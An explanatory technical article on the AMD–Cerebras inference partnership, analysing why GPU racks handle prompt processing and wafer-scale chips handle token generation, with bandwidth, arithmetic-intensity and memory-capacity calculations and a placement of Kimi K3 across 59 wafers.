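# Dividing inference work between AMD Helios racks and Cerebras wafer-scale engines

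## The partnership and the two stages of answering a request

AMD designs processors and graphics chips (GPUs). Cerebras builds computers around the Wafer-Scale Engine, a single chip that takes up most of a silicon wafer. In July 2026 the two companies announced a service that divides inference (running a trained AI model to answer requests) between their machines. AMD's Helios rack, which holds 72 GPUs along with host processors and networking, processes the user's prompt, a stage called prefill. The Wafer-Scale Engine then generates the answer, a stage called decode. Engineers call this arrangement disaggregated inference.

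The work is split because prefill and decode strain different parts of a computer. Prefill needs a great deal of arithmetic, while decode needs memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Nancy Zheng, who runs inference engineering at Cerebras, wrote in the abstract of a talk for the software conference QCon San Francisco that for years the industry ran both stages on the same hardware "and accepted the compromise".

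Some of the benefit of separating prefill from decode doesn't depend on wafer-scale chips. vLLM's *Next-Level Inference*, by engineers from AMD and Embedded LLM, describes how the two stages compete when they share GPUs, so that answer tokens arrive unevenly under load. The engineers separated the stages within a single server of eight AMD GPUs and got 2.5 times the goodput, the volume of requests served within set limits on delay.

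### One request from prompt to answer

Suppose a programmer gives a language model a large source file and asks which line causes a crash. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes, each often a word or part of a word. Suppose the prompt is 30,000 tokens long and the answer is 300.

All 30,000 prompt tokens are available from the start, so the GPUs can process them in parallel. Each time a GPU fetches a weight (one of the model's billions of learned numbers) from memory, it applies that weight to a large batch of tokens at once. Fetching therefore takes little time compared with the calculation, and the speed of prefill depends mainly on how fast the chips can do arithmetic.

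Prefill also produces a store of keys and values called the KV cache. In each layer of the model, every token has a key and a value, which are both lists of numbers. When the model later works on a new token, it compares that token's "query" with the keys of all the earlier tokens, turns the scores into proportions, and blends the earlier values in those proportions. The layer computes softmax(q·Kᵀ/√d)·V, where q is the new token's query, K and V hold the keys and values so far, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into proportions that add up to one. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the answer grows, so the machine can store and reuse them. This means the model doesn't have to reprocess the full input for every new token, according to documentation from Modular, which makes inference software.

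At this point the KV cache is in the GPUs' memory, and it has to cross a network before the Wafer-Scale Engine can continue the answer. For a long prompt, the cache can be gigabytes in size.

Decode produces one token at a time because the model needs each token to produce the next. A 300-token answer takes about 300 passes through the model, and the chip has to read the weights again on each pass. For a single user, each pass involves a lot of reading and little arithmetic. Cerebras's design suits this because it keeps the data in SRAM, fast memory on the processor itself, while a GPU relies on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it. Cerebras lists 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21 petabytes per second of bandwidth for its third-generation chip, used in its CS-3 computer. AMD lists 432 gigabytes of HBM and up to 23.3 terabytes per second for the MI455X, the GPU in a Helios rack. By those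 figures, one Cerebras chip has about 900 times the bandwidth of one GPU and about a tenth of its memory.

The programmer experiences all this as two numbers. Time to first token is the wait between sending the request and receiving the first token of the answer, and with a long prompt most of it is prefill. Generation speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives during decode. AMD calls it interactivity; other engineers often quote its inverse, the delay between one token and the next. The total wait is roughly:

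time to first token + (tokens in the answer − 1) ÷ generation speed

Suppose the first token takes two seconds, a round number chosen for illustration. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) reported support for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second. At that speed, the rest of the 300-token answer takes 0.4 seconds, and the programmer waits 2.4 seconds in all. At a tenth of that speed, the total would be 6 seconds. The faster decode saves 3.6 seconds, but even an infinitely fast wafer could save only another 0.4. With a long prompt and a short answer, most of the remaining wait is on AMD's half of the system. Cerebras's half would matter far more for a 3,000-token answer, which would take 6 seconds in all at 750 tokens per second and 42 seconds at a tenth of that speed.

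The operator of the data centre watches another number. Throughput is the total of tokens per second that the installation produces for all its users, and throughput per megawatt divides that total by the power the installation draws. If 1,000 users each receive 750 tokens per second from equipment drawing 3 megawatts, the figure is 250,000 tokens per second per megawatt. (AMD has quoted the same quantity per watt and per kilowatt. The unit makes no difference to a ratio between two systems.)

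On Cerebras's August earnings call, chief executive Andrew Feldman said that speed determines the user's experience and throughput determines the economics, according to 杨's *Cerebras电话会*, a Chinese translation of the call. He argued that GPUs can deliver high throughput only at low speed per user, and that their throughput falls steeply when an operator configures them to run faster. He said Cerebras's own machines have the opposite problem, with very high speed but moderate throughput. This is a vendor's view of the market, though Feldman was fairly candid about his own product's weakness.

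The programmer's request shows where that weakness comes from. In a wafer-only configuration, where Cerebras systems do both stages, the wafers must process 30,000 prompt tokens to produce a 300-token answer. If GPUs process the prompt instead, the wafers can use that time to generate other users' answers. The operator gains because the same wafers serve more users, even if each answer streams no faster. Both companies put the gain at up to fivefold in throughput per megawatt.

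### From the July announcement to production

In March 2026, Amazon (2026) announced a similar split with Cerebras, using Amazon's Trainium chips for prefill. AMD and Cerebras announced their agreement on 23 July, at AMD's Advancing AI 2026 event. In the joint press release, AMD (2026) called it a technical partnership. Cerebras "plans to deploy" Helios systems in its own data centres, and customers would get the combined service first through Cerebras Cloud, in the second half of 2026.

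Those are nearly all the public terms. The release specifies no number of racks, amount of power, price or commitment to buy. AMD gave more detail about other customers that day. *AAI 2026* (2026), a broader AMD release from the same event, lists up to 2 gigawatts of Helios capacity for the AI developer Anthropic, but has only one sentence on Cerebras, about "collaborating to deliver a combined solution". It is also unclear whom Cerebras would buy from. Helios is a reference design, and server makers will sell the actual systems, according to eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips*.

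The timetable then became more specific. On 29 July, SiliconANGLE (2026) published an interview with Cerebras's marketing chief that covered the plan to put Helios inside Cerebras data centres before the end of the year. On 12 August, Cerebras told investors that it had "stood up" disaggregated inference with AMD and that the solution "will be in production in Q4 2026". On the earnings call that day, Feldman described the product as Helios racks working with Cerebras's CS systems. He added that he considered the approach worthwhile with any GPU, and that operators who already own large numbers of GPUs could pair some with Cerebras machines.

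Cerebras reported the first production results on 17 November, about halfway through the promised quarter. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a deployment on the company's own cloud in which AMD's Instinct data-centre GPUs process prompts and CS-3 systems generate responses. The published measurement was taken on 14 November from one shared service running GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. Talpade does not say how many GPUs or CS-3 systems were used. Cerebras plans to extend the arrangement across "hundreds of megawatts" of its own and its partners' capacity by the end of 2027.

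### What the EPYC processors do

Some coverage of the July announcement gave a prominent role to EPYC, AMD's server processors. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference* also pairs "EPYC processors in Helios rack-scale infrastructure" with Cerebras's chips. In the opening paragraph, Tom's Hardware attributes low latency to AMD's CPUs and GPUs and high throughput to Cerebras's engines.

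Both points are misleading. AMD's release on the partnership never mentions EPYC and attributes the throughput to "AMD Instinct GPUs". The article's opening paragraph also reverses the roles. The companies describe Helios as the throughput engine and the Wafer-Scale Engine as the source of low latency. Later paragraphs of the article correctly assign prompt processing to Helios and token generation to the wafer.

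A Helios rack needs its EPYC processors to work. AMD specifies 18 sixth-generation EPYC chips, code-named Venice, alongside the 72 MI455X GPUs, or one for every four. These chips act as hosts, which run the operating system and serving software, take in requests, prepare data and launch work on the GPUs. The GPUs do most of the model's arithmetic. AMD describes the job of EPYC chips in AI host nodes as keeping the accelerators "fully fed". A host that is too slow can leave expensive GPUs idle, so the choice of processor affects how quickly a rack processes prompts. However, the processors play a supporting role, and neither company has attributed any of the claimed gain to them.

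The hosts are even less involved in moving the KV cache to the wafer, because Cerebras's transfer software uses RDMA (remote direct memory access), which copies data between the memories of two machines without passing it through their processors.

### Which AMD hardware is running

A split service built on AMD GPUs and CS-3 systems is in production, but whether it includes any Helios racks is undisclosed. Talpade refers to "AMD Instinct GPUs" without giving a model number or mentioning Helios. Zheng spoke at QCon San Francisco the day before Cerebras published its results. Her abstract describes a production platform spanning "GPUs" and the Wafer-Scale Engine but doesn't name the GPUs' maker.

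The Instinct name covers several generations of GPUs. Helios uses the MI455X, but the older MI355X and MI300X are also Instinct GPUs, as is the MI350P, a card for ordinary servers that AMD launched at the July event. AMD and Embedded LLM separated prefill from decode on eight MI300Xs, so AMD's older hardware can already do the job that Cerebras needs done. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't require Helios either. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 120 gigabytes, which would fit in the 144 gigabytes of a single MI350P, though Cerebras could still process its prompts on a 72-GPU Helios rack with 31 terabytes of memory.

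Helios racks may have reached Cerebras by mid-November. AMD described Helios as "now in production" on 23 July and said that Meta had begun testing workloads on the racks. Other signs suggest that supply was tight. OpenAI, a far larger Helios customer, expected to bring its first racks online only in the fourth quarter. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported around the time of the event that Helios production was ramping up slowly, which it attributed to AMD's use of trays with internal cables. Cerebras also said less than three weeks after the July event that it had already "stood up" a system with AMD. Doing so that quickly would have been harder with a brand-new rack than with GPUs that AMD had been shipping for a year or more.

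The November wording also omits the name Helios, which is slight evidence that the deployment did not use it. The two companies had promoted the pairing under that name since July, and Talpade specifies the Cerebras hardware down to its generation. When NVIDIA announced its own partnership with Cerebras on 1 December, it named the GPU system for the initial deployment, the GB300 NVL72 rack. But Cerebras may have had commercial reasons for using a generic term, or may have wanted to show infrastructure partners that its design works with whatever GPUs they own.

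The gap affects what a buyer can infer from the November result about the product announced in July. AMD and Cerebras modelled their July figure for Helios racks running a trillion-parameter model. The November figure was measured, but with a much smaller model on Instinct GPUs of an unstated generation. It is evidence that splitting work between AMD GPUs and wafers is worthwhile, but until Cerebras identifies those GPUs, an operator cannot use it to work out how many prompts a Helios rack would handle.

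## Deciding which machine takes which stage

Cerebras has agreed to divide the work in the same way with Amazon and, as Peddie reported in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (2026), with NVIDIA. The division is based on how much arithmetic each stage does with the data it fetches, so it isn't specific to AMD's hardware.

### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The matching ratio for a chip is its peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. If the program's intensity is lower than the chip's ratio, the arithmetic units are sometimes idle because data arrives too slowly, and faster memory would help. If it is higher, memory supplies data fast enough, and only faster arithmetic would help.

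Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying the numbers that represent tokens by matrices of weights. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, give a formula for the intensity of one such multiplication. If M tokens pass through a matrix with K rows and N columns, and each number takes up b bytes, then:

intensity = 2·M·K·N ÷ (b·(M·K + K·N + M·N))

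The numerator is the number of operations, with one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token. The denominator is the number of bytes for the input values, the weights, and the results. When the number of tokens, M, is small, the weights make up nearly all of those bytes, and the intensity is approximately 2M/b. With 4-bit numbers, b is half a byte, so the intensity is about four times the number of tokens.

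For a given matrix of 8,000 by 8,000 weights at 4 bits, the intensity depends on how many tokens share each fetch of the weights. When the model generates an answer for the programmer from the earlier example, it handles one new token at a time, so M is 1 and the intensity is 4. When it reads the 30,000-token prompt, M is 30,000 and the intensity is about 14,000. If 100 users receive answers at the same time, M is 100 and the intensity is about 390.

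### What the chips offer

The table lists peak figures. A petaflop is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second, and an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.

| | One MI455X GPU | Helios rack (72 GPUs) | One WSE-3 wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 40.3 petaflops | 2.9 exaflops | not listed |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 20.1 petaflops | 1.4 exaflops | 15.6 petaflops |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 5.0 petaflops | about 0.36 exaflops | 15.6 petaflops |
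| Main memory | 432 GB of HBM | 31 TB of HBM | 44 GB of SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 1.7 PB/s | 21 PB/s |

The GPU figures come from AMD's white paper on the chip's architecture, and the rack's 16-bit figure is 72 times that of one GPU. The wafer's memory figures come from Cerebras' *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (March 2026).

Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for the wafer. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras gets that number by assuming that the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications because they involve a zero. Without that assumption, the figure is 15.6 petaflops. AMD's 16-bit figure does not depend on skipping zeros; its product page lists a separate, doubled figure for data with a regular pattern of zeros. When neither chip skips zeros, a wafer has about as much 16-bit computing power as three MI455X GPUs, but less 8-bit computing power than one.

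The wafer's ratio of arithmetic throughput to bandwidth is 0.74 operations per byte. The MI455X's ratio is about 220 at 16 bits, 860 at 8 bits and 1,730 at 4 bits.

These ratios are the reason for the division of labour. At an intensity of 4, the MI455X's memory can supply enough data for about 93 teraflops, which is 0.2% of the chip's 4-bit peak. The wafer's SRAM can supply enough for 84 petaflops, over five times what its cores can perform. So on paper the wafer can use all its arithmetic capacity for a single user's answer, while the GPU can use almost none. At an intensity of 14,000, the GPU can use all its capacity too. The wafer's extra bandwidth then provides no benefit, and the wafer has roughly the arithmetic capacity of one GPU despite being very large and expensive.

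These figures are all theoretical peaks. Real software reaches only a fraction of them, and that fraction varies by chip, but the two ratios differ by more than a thousandfold, which leaves plenty of room for error.

### Batches and mixture-of-experts models

GPU operators can keep more of a chip's arithmetic units busy by batching, or generating answers for many users in the same pass so that each weight is fetched once for all of them. At four operations per byte per token, an MI455X would need about 430 simultaneous users to keep its 4-bit arithmetic units busy.

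That calculation is for a dense model, in which every token uses every weight. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. In these models, each layer has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. AMD notes in its white paper that this design changes the usual relationship between computation and memory bandwidth.

Suppose each layer has 384 experts and the router picks 8 per token. A batch of 48 users makes 384 picks, an average of one per expert. If the picks are random, some coincide and the batch uses about 244 different experts, so each expert that the GPU fetches serves only 1.6 users on average. Reaching 430 users per expert would take a batch of more than 20,000 users.

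Even spread across the experts, a 30,000-token prompt gives each one about 625 tokens. The resulting intensity is around 2,500 if we count only the weights, which is still above the GPU's ratio. A 1,000-token prompt gives each expert about 21 tokens and an intensity near 80, which leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. The usual description of prefill as limited by arithmetic is therefore true of long prompts, or of short ones that the operator processes together.

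Batching also doesn't reduce the KV cache reads needed for each token. Decode has to read both the weights and the cache for every token (Stratechery, *The Inference Shift*, 2026). Users share the weights, but each has a separate cache, so the chip must read 100 caches for 100 users. Long conversations therefore keep the arithmetic intensity of decode low even when the machine is serving many users. In prefill, by contrast, the chip can use each key it fetches for many tokens of the same prompt.

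### The bandwidth limit on generation speed

A model with a trillion parameters might use 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits each, those 32 billion take up 16 GB. If a chip must read all 16 GB for each token and does nothing else, its maximum speed for one user, in tokens per second, is its memory bandwidth divided by 16 GB.

| Hardware | Bandwidth | Limit for one user |
|---|---|---|
| One MI455X | 23.3 TB/s | about 1,460 tokens per second |
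| Helios rack | 1.68 PB/s | about 105,000 tokens per second |
| One WSE-3 | 21 PB/s | about 1.3 million tokens per second |

The calculation leaves out the KV cache and the size of the whole model, which at 500 GB is too large for one GPU or one wafer. A rack can divide each layer among its GPUs so that they all read at once, which is why its limit is 72 times that of a single GPU. Cerebras places different layers on different wafers, which work one after another on each token. Adding wafers makes room for the model but doesn't raise the limit of 1.3 million.

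GPU systems in practice run far below the rack limit of 105,000 tokens per second, so that limit doesn't make a wafer unnecessary. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, put NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs at a theoretical 200 tokens per second per user, and at about 100 with a reasonable number of users.

One cause is communication: for every token, GPUs that share a layer must exchange results before any of them can start on the next layer. The other cause is economic. A rack that serves one user at a time earns very little, so the operator serves many at once, and each pass then has to read more data. The next table applies the bandwidth limit to a Helios rack running the same trillion-parameter model, again with 8 of 384 experts chosen at random for each token.

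| Users in the batch | Weights read per pass | Limit per user | Limit for the whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 105,000 tokens/s | 105,000 tokens/s |
| 48 | 320 GB | 5,200 tokens/s | 250,000 tokens/s |
| 1,000 | 500 GB | 3,400 tokens/s | 3.4 million tokens/s |

The first few dozen users slow each pass the most, because nearly every one brings in new experts for the rack to read. After that, the rack is already reading almost the entire model, so further users slow it only a little. Going from 48 users to 1,000 reduces each user's speed by about a third and multiplies the rack's output by 13.

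If each of the 1,000 users has a 2 GB cache, every pass must read another 2,000 GB, which lowers the limit per user to about 670 tokens per second. Communication delays reduce the speed further. Together, these factors help explain why real GPU speeds are about 100 tokens per second.

### What limits the wafer once bandwidth does not

The wafer also runs far below its bandwidth limit. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) gives speeds of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second for models with several trillion parameters. The models ran on the WSE-3 Turbo, a version of the wafer with twice the bandwidth, used in Cerebras's newer CS-4 system. For the smaller GPT-OSS-120B, StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* reports a company figure of more than 4,400 tokens per second. The Turbo's bandwidth would allow 360,000 tokens per second even if it read all 120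 billion parameters at one byte each for every token.

Arithmetic would limit a WSE-3 to about 244,000 tokens per second on the trillion-parameter model. Each token needs about 64 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each of the 32 billion parameters it uses, and the WSE-3 runs at 15.6 petaflops. This limit is well below the bandwidth limit, as expected from the wafer's low ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, but still about a hundred times the speeds that users get.

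Part of the remaining gap comes from how engineers count bandwidth on a wafer. The figure of 21 petabytes per second is the combined bandwidth of a huge number of small SRAM banks, each next to its own core, all reading at once. When a token passes through one layer, only the banks that hold that layer's weights can contribute, while the rest of the wafer works on other users' tokens or is idle.

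By the published figures, reading all 44 GB at 21 petabytes per second takes 2.1 microseconds, so reading a single full bank takes 2.1 microseconds too. If a layer's weights fill the banks they are in, reading the layer takes that long, however little of the wafer it occupies. A model with 60 layers then needs 126 microseconds per token, which limits it to about 8,000 tokens per second. Cerebras can raise this limit by spreading each expert thinly over many banks, so that each bank holds less to read. But reaching the limit of 1.3 million would require all the banks to work on one user's token at once, which they can't do because the layers have to run in order.

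Moving data between wafers also adds delay. Xie and colleagues put it at 5 microseconds through the CS-3's network switches and 2 microseconds over the CS-4's direct links. The trillion-parameter model needs at least 12 WSE-3 wafers to hold its weights. On CS-3 systems, the transfers through all 12 and back to the first for the next token take 60 microseconds. Reading 16 GB at the full headline bandwidth would take less than 1 microsecond.

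At 2,000 tokens per second, each token takes 500 microseconds, or about 8 microseconds for each of 60 layers. Transit and SRAM reads account for some of this. Much of the rest is presumably coordination within the wafer, where cores must combine partial results and wait for the slowest core before starting the next step. These delays barely depend on memory bandwidth, which is why a chip with 2,000 times the bandwidth of NVIDIA's Rubin GPU is claimed to be only 30 times as fast.

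Xie and colleagues expect about 2,000 tokens per second per user from the CS-3 on frontier models and nearly 4,000 from the CS-4, and they attribute the improvement to the doubled memory bandwidth. They may be right, but it would be hard to tell from the speeds alone, because Cerebras doubled the bandwidth by doubling the clock speed of the same wafer, which also speeds up the arithmetic and the traffic between cores.

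An operator wants a wafer to serve many users as well as answer each one quickly. The number of users it can serve depends on memory capacity, because every active request needs room in SRAM for its KV cache. Chieng explains that Cerebras keeps the wafers busy by having each part of the model work on a different request, or small group of requests, at the same time. Larger groups raise total output but slow each answer. Whatever the group size, the space left after storing the weights limits how many requests can be active at once. This limited space also matters when deciding whether the wafers should process prompts as well.

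### Reconciling Cerebras's bandwidth ratios

Cerebras has published several ratios between its bandwidth and a GPU's, and they differ by more than a factor of five. Most of the differences arise because the ratios compare different pairs of chips.

| Published ratio | Wafer bandwidth | GPU memory bandwidth | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 times an H100 | 21 PB/s (WSE-3) | 3.35 TB/s | 6,300 |
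| 1,000–2,000 times a B200 | 21 PB/s (WSE-3) | 8 TB/s | 2,625 |
| 5,400 times a GB300 | 43.2 PB/s (WSE-3 Turbo) | 8 TB/s | 5,400 |
| 2,000 times a Rubin | 43.2 PB/s (WSE-3 Turbo) | about 22 TB/s | 1,960 |

Cerebras made the B200 comparison in March 2026, when the WSE-3 was its current chip. The claimed ratio is lower than dividing one chip's bandwidth by the other's would give, and Cerebras doesn't define the "effective" bandwidth it refers to. The company may have allowed for the difference between peak and achieved rates, or for the GPU's caches.

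The GB300 comparison comes from Talpade's November account of the production deployment. The jump is due to the wafer, since NVIDIA's GB300 has the same HBM bandwidth as the B200. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* lists 43.2 petabytes per second for the WSE-3 Turbo, and dividing that by the GB300's 8 terabytes per second gives exactly 5,400. But the deployment Talpade describes used CS-3 systems, which contain the original WSE-3, so the right ratio is about 2,600.

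Talpade also gives the wafer 350 times the SRAM capacity of a GB300. This compares the wafer's 44 GB with the GPU's roughly 126 MB of fast on-chip memory, while the bandwidth ratio in the same sentence uses the GPU's HBM. Each comparison is defensible alone, but together they suggest that the wafer leads in both memory capacity and bandwidth. Compared with the GPU's HBM on both measures, the wafer has 2,600 or 5,400 times the bandwidth but less than a sixth of the capacity. Wccftech's *Cerebras Intros 3rd Gen Wafer-Scale Chip For AI* shows the same mixture in the original WSE-3 figures, with 7,000 times the bandwidth of an H100 and 880 times its on-chip memory.

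In March, SiliconANGLE reported 27 petabytes per second of "internal memory bandwidth", over 200 times that of NVLink, the connection between NVIDIA's GPUs. That figure matches the bandwidth of the wafer's fabric, the wiring that carries data from core to core, which Wccftech lists at 214 petabits (26.75 petabytes) per second. Comparing a fabric with NVLink makes sense, but the figure doesn't measure how fast the cores can read weights.

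None of the published ratios is the right one for choosing between the machines in the AMD partnership. The wafer's 900-fold lead over a single MI455X falls to 12.5-fold against a full Helios rack.

### Why the wafers should not read the prompts too

An operator might reasonably ask why GPUs are needed, since the wafers can process prompts too. A WSE-3 may have little computing power for its size, but its peak rate is still 15.6 petaflops. Reading a 30,000-token prompt with the trillion-parameter model takes about 1.9 quadrillion operations, excluding the comparisons between tokens. At its peak rate, a WSE-3 could perform them in 0.12 seconds, while an MI455X working at 8 bits would take just under 0.1. Wafer-only systems have processed prompts for years, and when Cerebras announced its partnership with Amazon, it said that running both stages on its own machines was still ideal for customers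 with a changing mix of requests.

Reading prompts on a wafer takes up time it could spend writing answers, the job that other chips do badly. Each prompt token takes about as much arithmetic as an answer token, so reading one 30,000-token prompt takes about as much arithmetic as writing 100 answers of 300 tokens. In practice, the wafer would write fewer than 100 answers in the time it takes to read that prompt, because the delays described above keep it from running at its peak during decode.

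The gain depends on the share of their time that the wafers were spending on prompts. If that share is p, moving the prompts to GPUs lets the same wafers produce 1/(1 − p) times as many answers. A share of 80% gives a factor of five, and a share of 20% gives only 1.25. The GPUs also use power, so a fivefold gain per megawatt requires a share above 80%. That is plausible for a service with long prompts and short answers, but the share could be lower for other kinds of traffic.

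How much power the GPUs add depends on their efficiency, which is well above the wafer's. Xie and colleagues put the WSE-3's power draw at 25 kilowatts, which works out to 0.6 petaflops per kilowatt. The technology site AlgeriaTech puts the Helios rack's draw at nearly 245 kilowatts. If that is about right, the rack delivers 5.7 petaflops per kilowatt at 8 bits, nine times as much as the wafer. At 16 bits it delivers only about 2.4 times as much, so the benefit of using GPUs for prompts depends heavily on whether the model stays accurate with low-precision arithmetic.

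TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* reported that the previous wafer, the WSE-2, also delivered less arithmetic per watt than the leading GPUs. According to TechInsights, Cerebras withheld the figure for years, though memory usually limits large models anyway. That defence holds for decode but not for long prompts.

The CS-4 hardly changes the comparison. Its wafers have twice the arithmetic throughput of the CS-3's but draw nearly twice the power, and Xie and colleagues see at best a slight improvement in performance per watt. Cerebras claims ten times the throughput per watt, but the doubled clock alone can't account for that figure.

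SRAM is even scarcer than wafer time. While a wafer processes a prompt, the growing KV cache takes up space that could hold the caches of users who are already receiving answers. A Helios rack has as much memory as about 700 wafers, so it can hold a long prompt's cache much more easily. Cerebras can't expect better manufacturing to solve the problem, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking between chip generations, as Xie and colleagues note. The wafer's capacity rose only from 40 GB to 44 GB between the WSE-2 and the WSE-3, even though the number of logic transistors grew by about half, and the Turbo still has 44 GB. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a plan to stack ordinary memory (DRAM) on top of the wafer, but only for the CS-6, two generations after the CS-4.

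GPUs also have an opportunity cost, though a smaller one. Stratechery observes that a GPU underuses its costly HBM during prefill and its arithmetic during decode. An MI455X used only for prefill wastes much of its 23.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so an operator who buys a Helios rack for that stage is paying for bandwidth that long prompts don't need.

A cheaper GPU with the same arithmetic speed and less memory would suit prefill better, and AMD may already have one. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reported on 16 November that the company was adding the MI450X, which has less memory than the MI455X but keeps the rack's throughput. A prefill rack still has to hold the model's weights and the caches of the prompts it is processing, but the trillion-parameter model's weights take up only 500 GB of a Helios rack's 31 TB, which leaves plenty of memory to spare.

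## Fitting a large model on the wafers

The trillion-parameter model uses only a small part of a Helios rack's memory, but it is far too large for one wafer. Each wafer holds 44 GB, so the model's 500 GB of weights need at least 12 wafers, not counting space for a KV cache.

In practice, 12 wafers would be too few. If the model has 60 layers of equal size, each layer takes up 8.3 GB, and five of them leave only 2.3 GB free on a wafer. The caches of all the active requests would have to share that space with the wafer's working data. With three layers per wafer, the model needs 20 wafers, and each has 19 GB free.

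One example is Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cerebras spreads its weights over multiple wafers, stores them in their original 4-bit form and does the arithmetic at 16 bits. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the model's speed at 981 tokens per second.

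### Why the weights have to stay on the wafers

An operator can't make up for the shortage of SRAM by keeping weights in cheaper memory nearby, because a wafer's connection to the outside is slow. Xie and colleagues put its bandwidth at 150 gigabytes per second for a CS-3, a sixth of the bandwidth one NVIDIA Blackwell GPU has to other GPUs. The trillion-parameter model reads 16 GB of weights for each token. Reading them through that connection would take about a tenth of a second, so a user would get at most nine tokens per second.

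The slow connection is a side effect of making one chip out of a whole wafer. The factory prints the same pattern 84 times across the silicon, and the copies must be identical for their wiring to join up. Any circuits Cerebras added for outside connections would therefore appear in all 84 copies. Most would be unusable in the middle of the wafer and would take up space that could hold cores or memory.

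This also rules out the usual GPU arrangement, in which many chips share each layer. Cerebras instead places whole layers on different wafers, a method called pipeline parallelism. Only activations, the intermediate numbers one layer passes to the next, have to cross between wafers. Xie and colleagues consider pipeline parallelism the only workable option even on the newer CS-4, because the delay and limited bandwidth between wafers still make it impractical to spread one layer's experts over several wafers.

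### Placing Kimi K3 on 59 wafers

Chieng works through how to place Kimi K3, a larger Moonshot model with about 3 trillion parameters in 93 layers, on Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo (WSE-3T) wafers. Chieng assumes 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache and requests that average 256,000 tokens.

At half a byte each, 3 trillion parameters take up 1,500 GB, or about 16 GB per layer. Two layers would fit on a wafer with 12 GB to spare. Whether Cerebras puts two on each wafer depends on how the layers store information about earlier tokens.

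Kimi K3 uses full attention in 24 of its layers. This is the method described earlier, in which the cache grows by one entry for every token. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which uses each new token to update a fixed-size block of numbers. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the SGLang inference software, points out that a server running Kimi K3 therefore has to manage two kinds of state.

| | Linear-attention layers | Full-attention layers |
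|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 69 | 24 |
| Layers per wafer | 2 | 1 |
| Weights per wafer | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Space left per wafer | 12 GB | 28 GB |
| Wafers needed | 35 | 24 |

Packing 1,500 GB into SRAM with no gaps would take 35 wafers. Keeping each layer on a single wafer raises the number to 47, and giving each full-attention layer a wafer to itself raises it to the final total of 59.

(Chieng calls the full-attention layers "dense". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, lists just one dense layer, because there the word means a layer without experts.)

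The inputs are round numbers, but a more careful estimate gives the same count. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes the layers slightly smaller. But the attention weights and some other parts aren't compressed to 4 bits, and the compressed weights need a scale factor for every 32 values, which both make the layers larger. If the uncompressed parts use 16 bits and each scale factor uses one byte, a typical layer comes to about 17 GB, so two still fit on a wafer.

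### How a token moves through the wafers

Chieng compares the wafers to an assembly line. The weights stay in place, and the activations for a token travel from wafer to wafer until the last wafer produces the next token. In the illustration, wafer 1 runs layers 1 and 2, wafer 2 runs layers 3 and 4, and so on.

The actual layer order complicates this. SemiAnalysis lists the full-attention layers as every fourth one up to layer 92, plus layer 93, so the linear layers come in runs of three. To fill wafers with pairs, Cerebras would have to put the last layer of one run with the first layer of the next, even though a full-attention layer on another wafer comes between them. A token would visit such a wafer twice. Each token would make 70 crossings between wafers, counting the return to the start. A layout in strict layer order would also need 70 crossings but would take 70 wafers.

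Each crossing takes about 2 microseconds, so 70 crossings take about 140 microseconds. Chieng gives speeds of 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second, or roughly 500 to 1,000 microseconds per token. Crossings would account for roughly a seventh to a quarter of the time per token.

Almost all of the crossing time is fixed delay, because there is little data to send. The activations for one token are 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits. Kimi K3 sends more than this, since its later layers also use saved outputs from earlier ones. If it saves one set of outputs for each block of 12 layers, the data sent per token grows to around 115 kilobytes by the end of the model. Even that takes only 0.4 microseconds at the CS-4's 300 gigabytes per second.

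The model has to finish one token before it can start the next, so a single request occupies only one wafer at a time and leaves the other 58 idle. Cerebras therefore has each wafer work on a different request, or on a small group of requests called a micro-batch. The number of requests in progress is roughly the number of pipeline stages times the micro-batch size.

With one stage per wafer, the operator needs at least 59 active requests to avoid idle wafers. In production, Cerebras divides the work into much finer stages, which raises that minimum. Each request needs a KV cache in SRAM.

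### How many requests fit

On each full-attention wafer, the weights leave about 28 GB for caches. Kimi K3 stores keys and values in a compressed form, with 576 numbers per token in each full-attention layer. At one byte per number, the cache for one request in one layer is:

256,000 tokens × 576 bytes ≈ 147 MB

Dividing 28 GB by 147 MB gives about 190 requests. Each of the 24 full-attention wafers holds its own layer's part of every request's cache, so they all fill up together. The whole installation of 59 wafers can therefore hold about 190 requests of that length at once, or about three per wafer.

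Without the compression, separate keys and values for all 96 of the model's attention heads would take more than 50 times as much space, and only three requests would fit.

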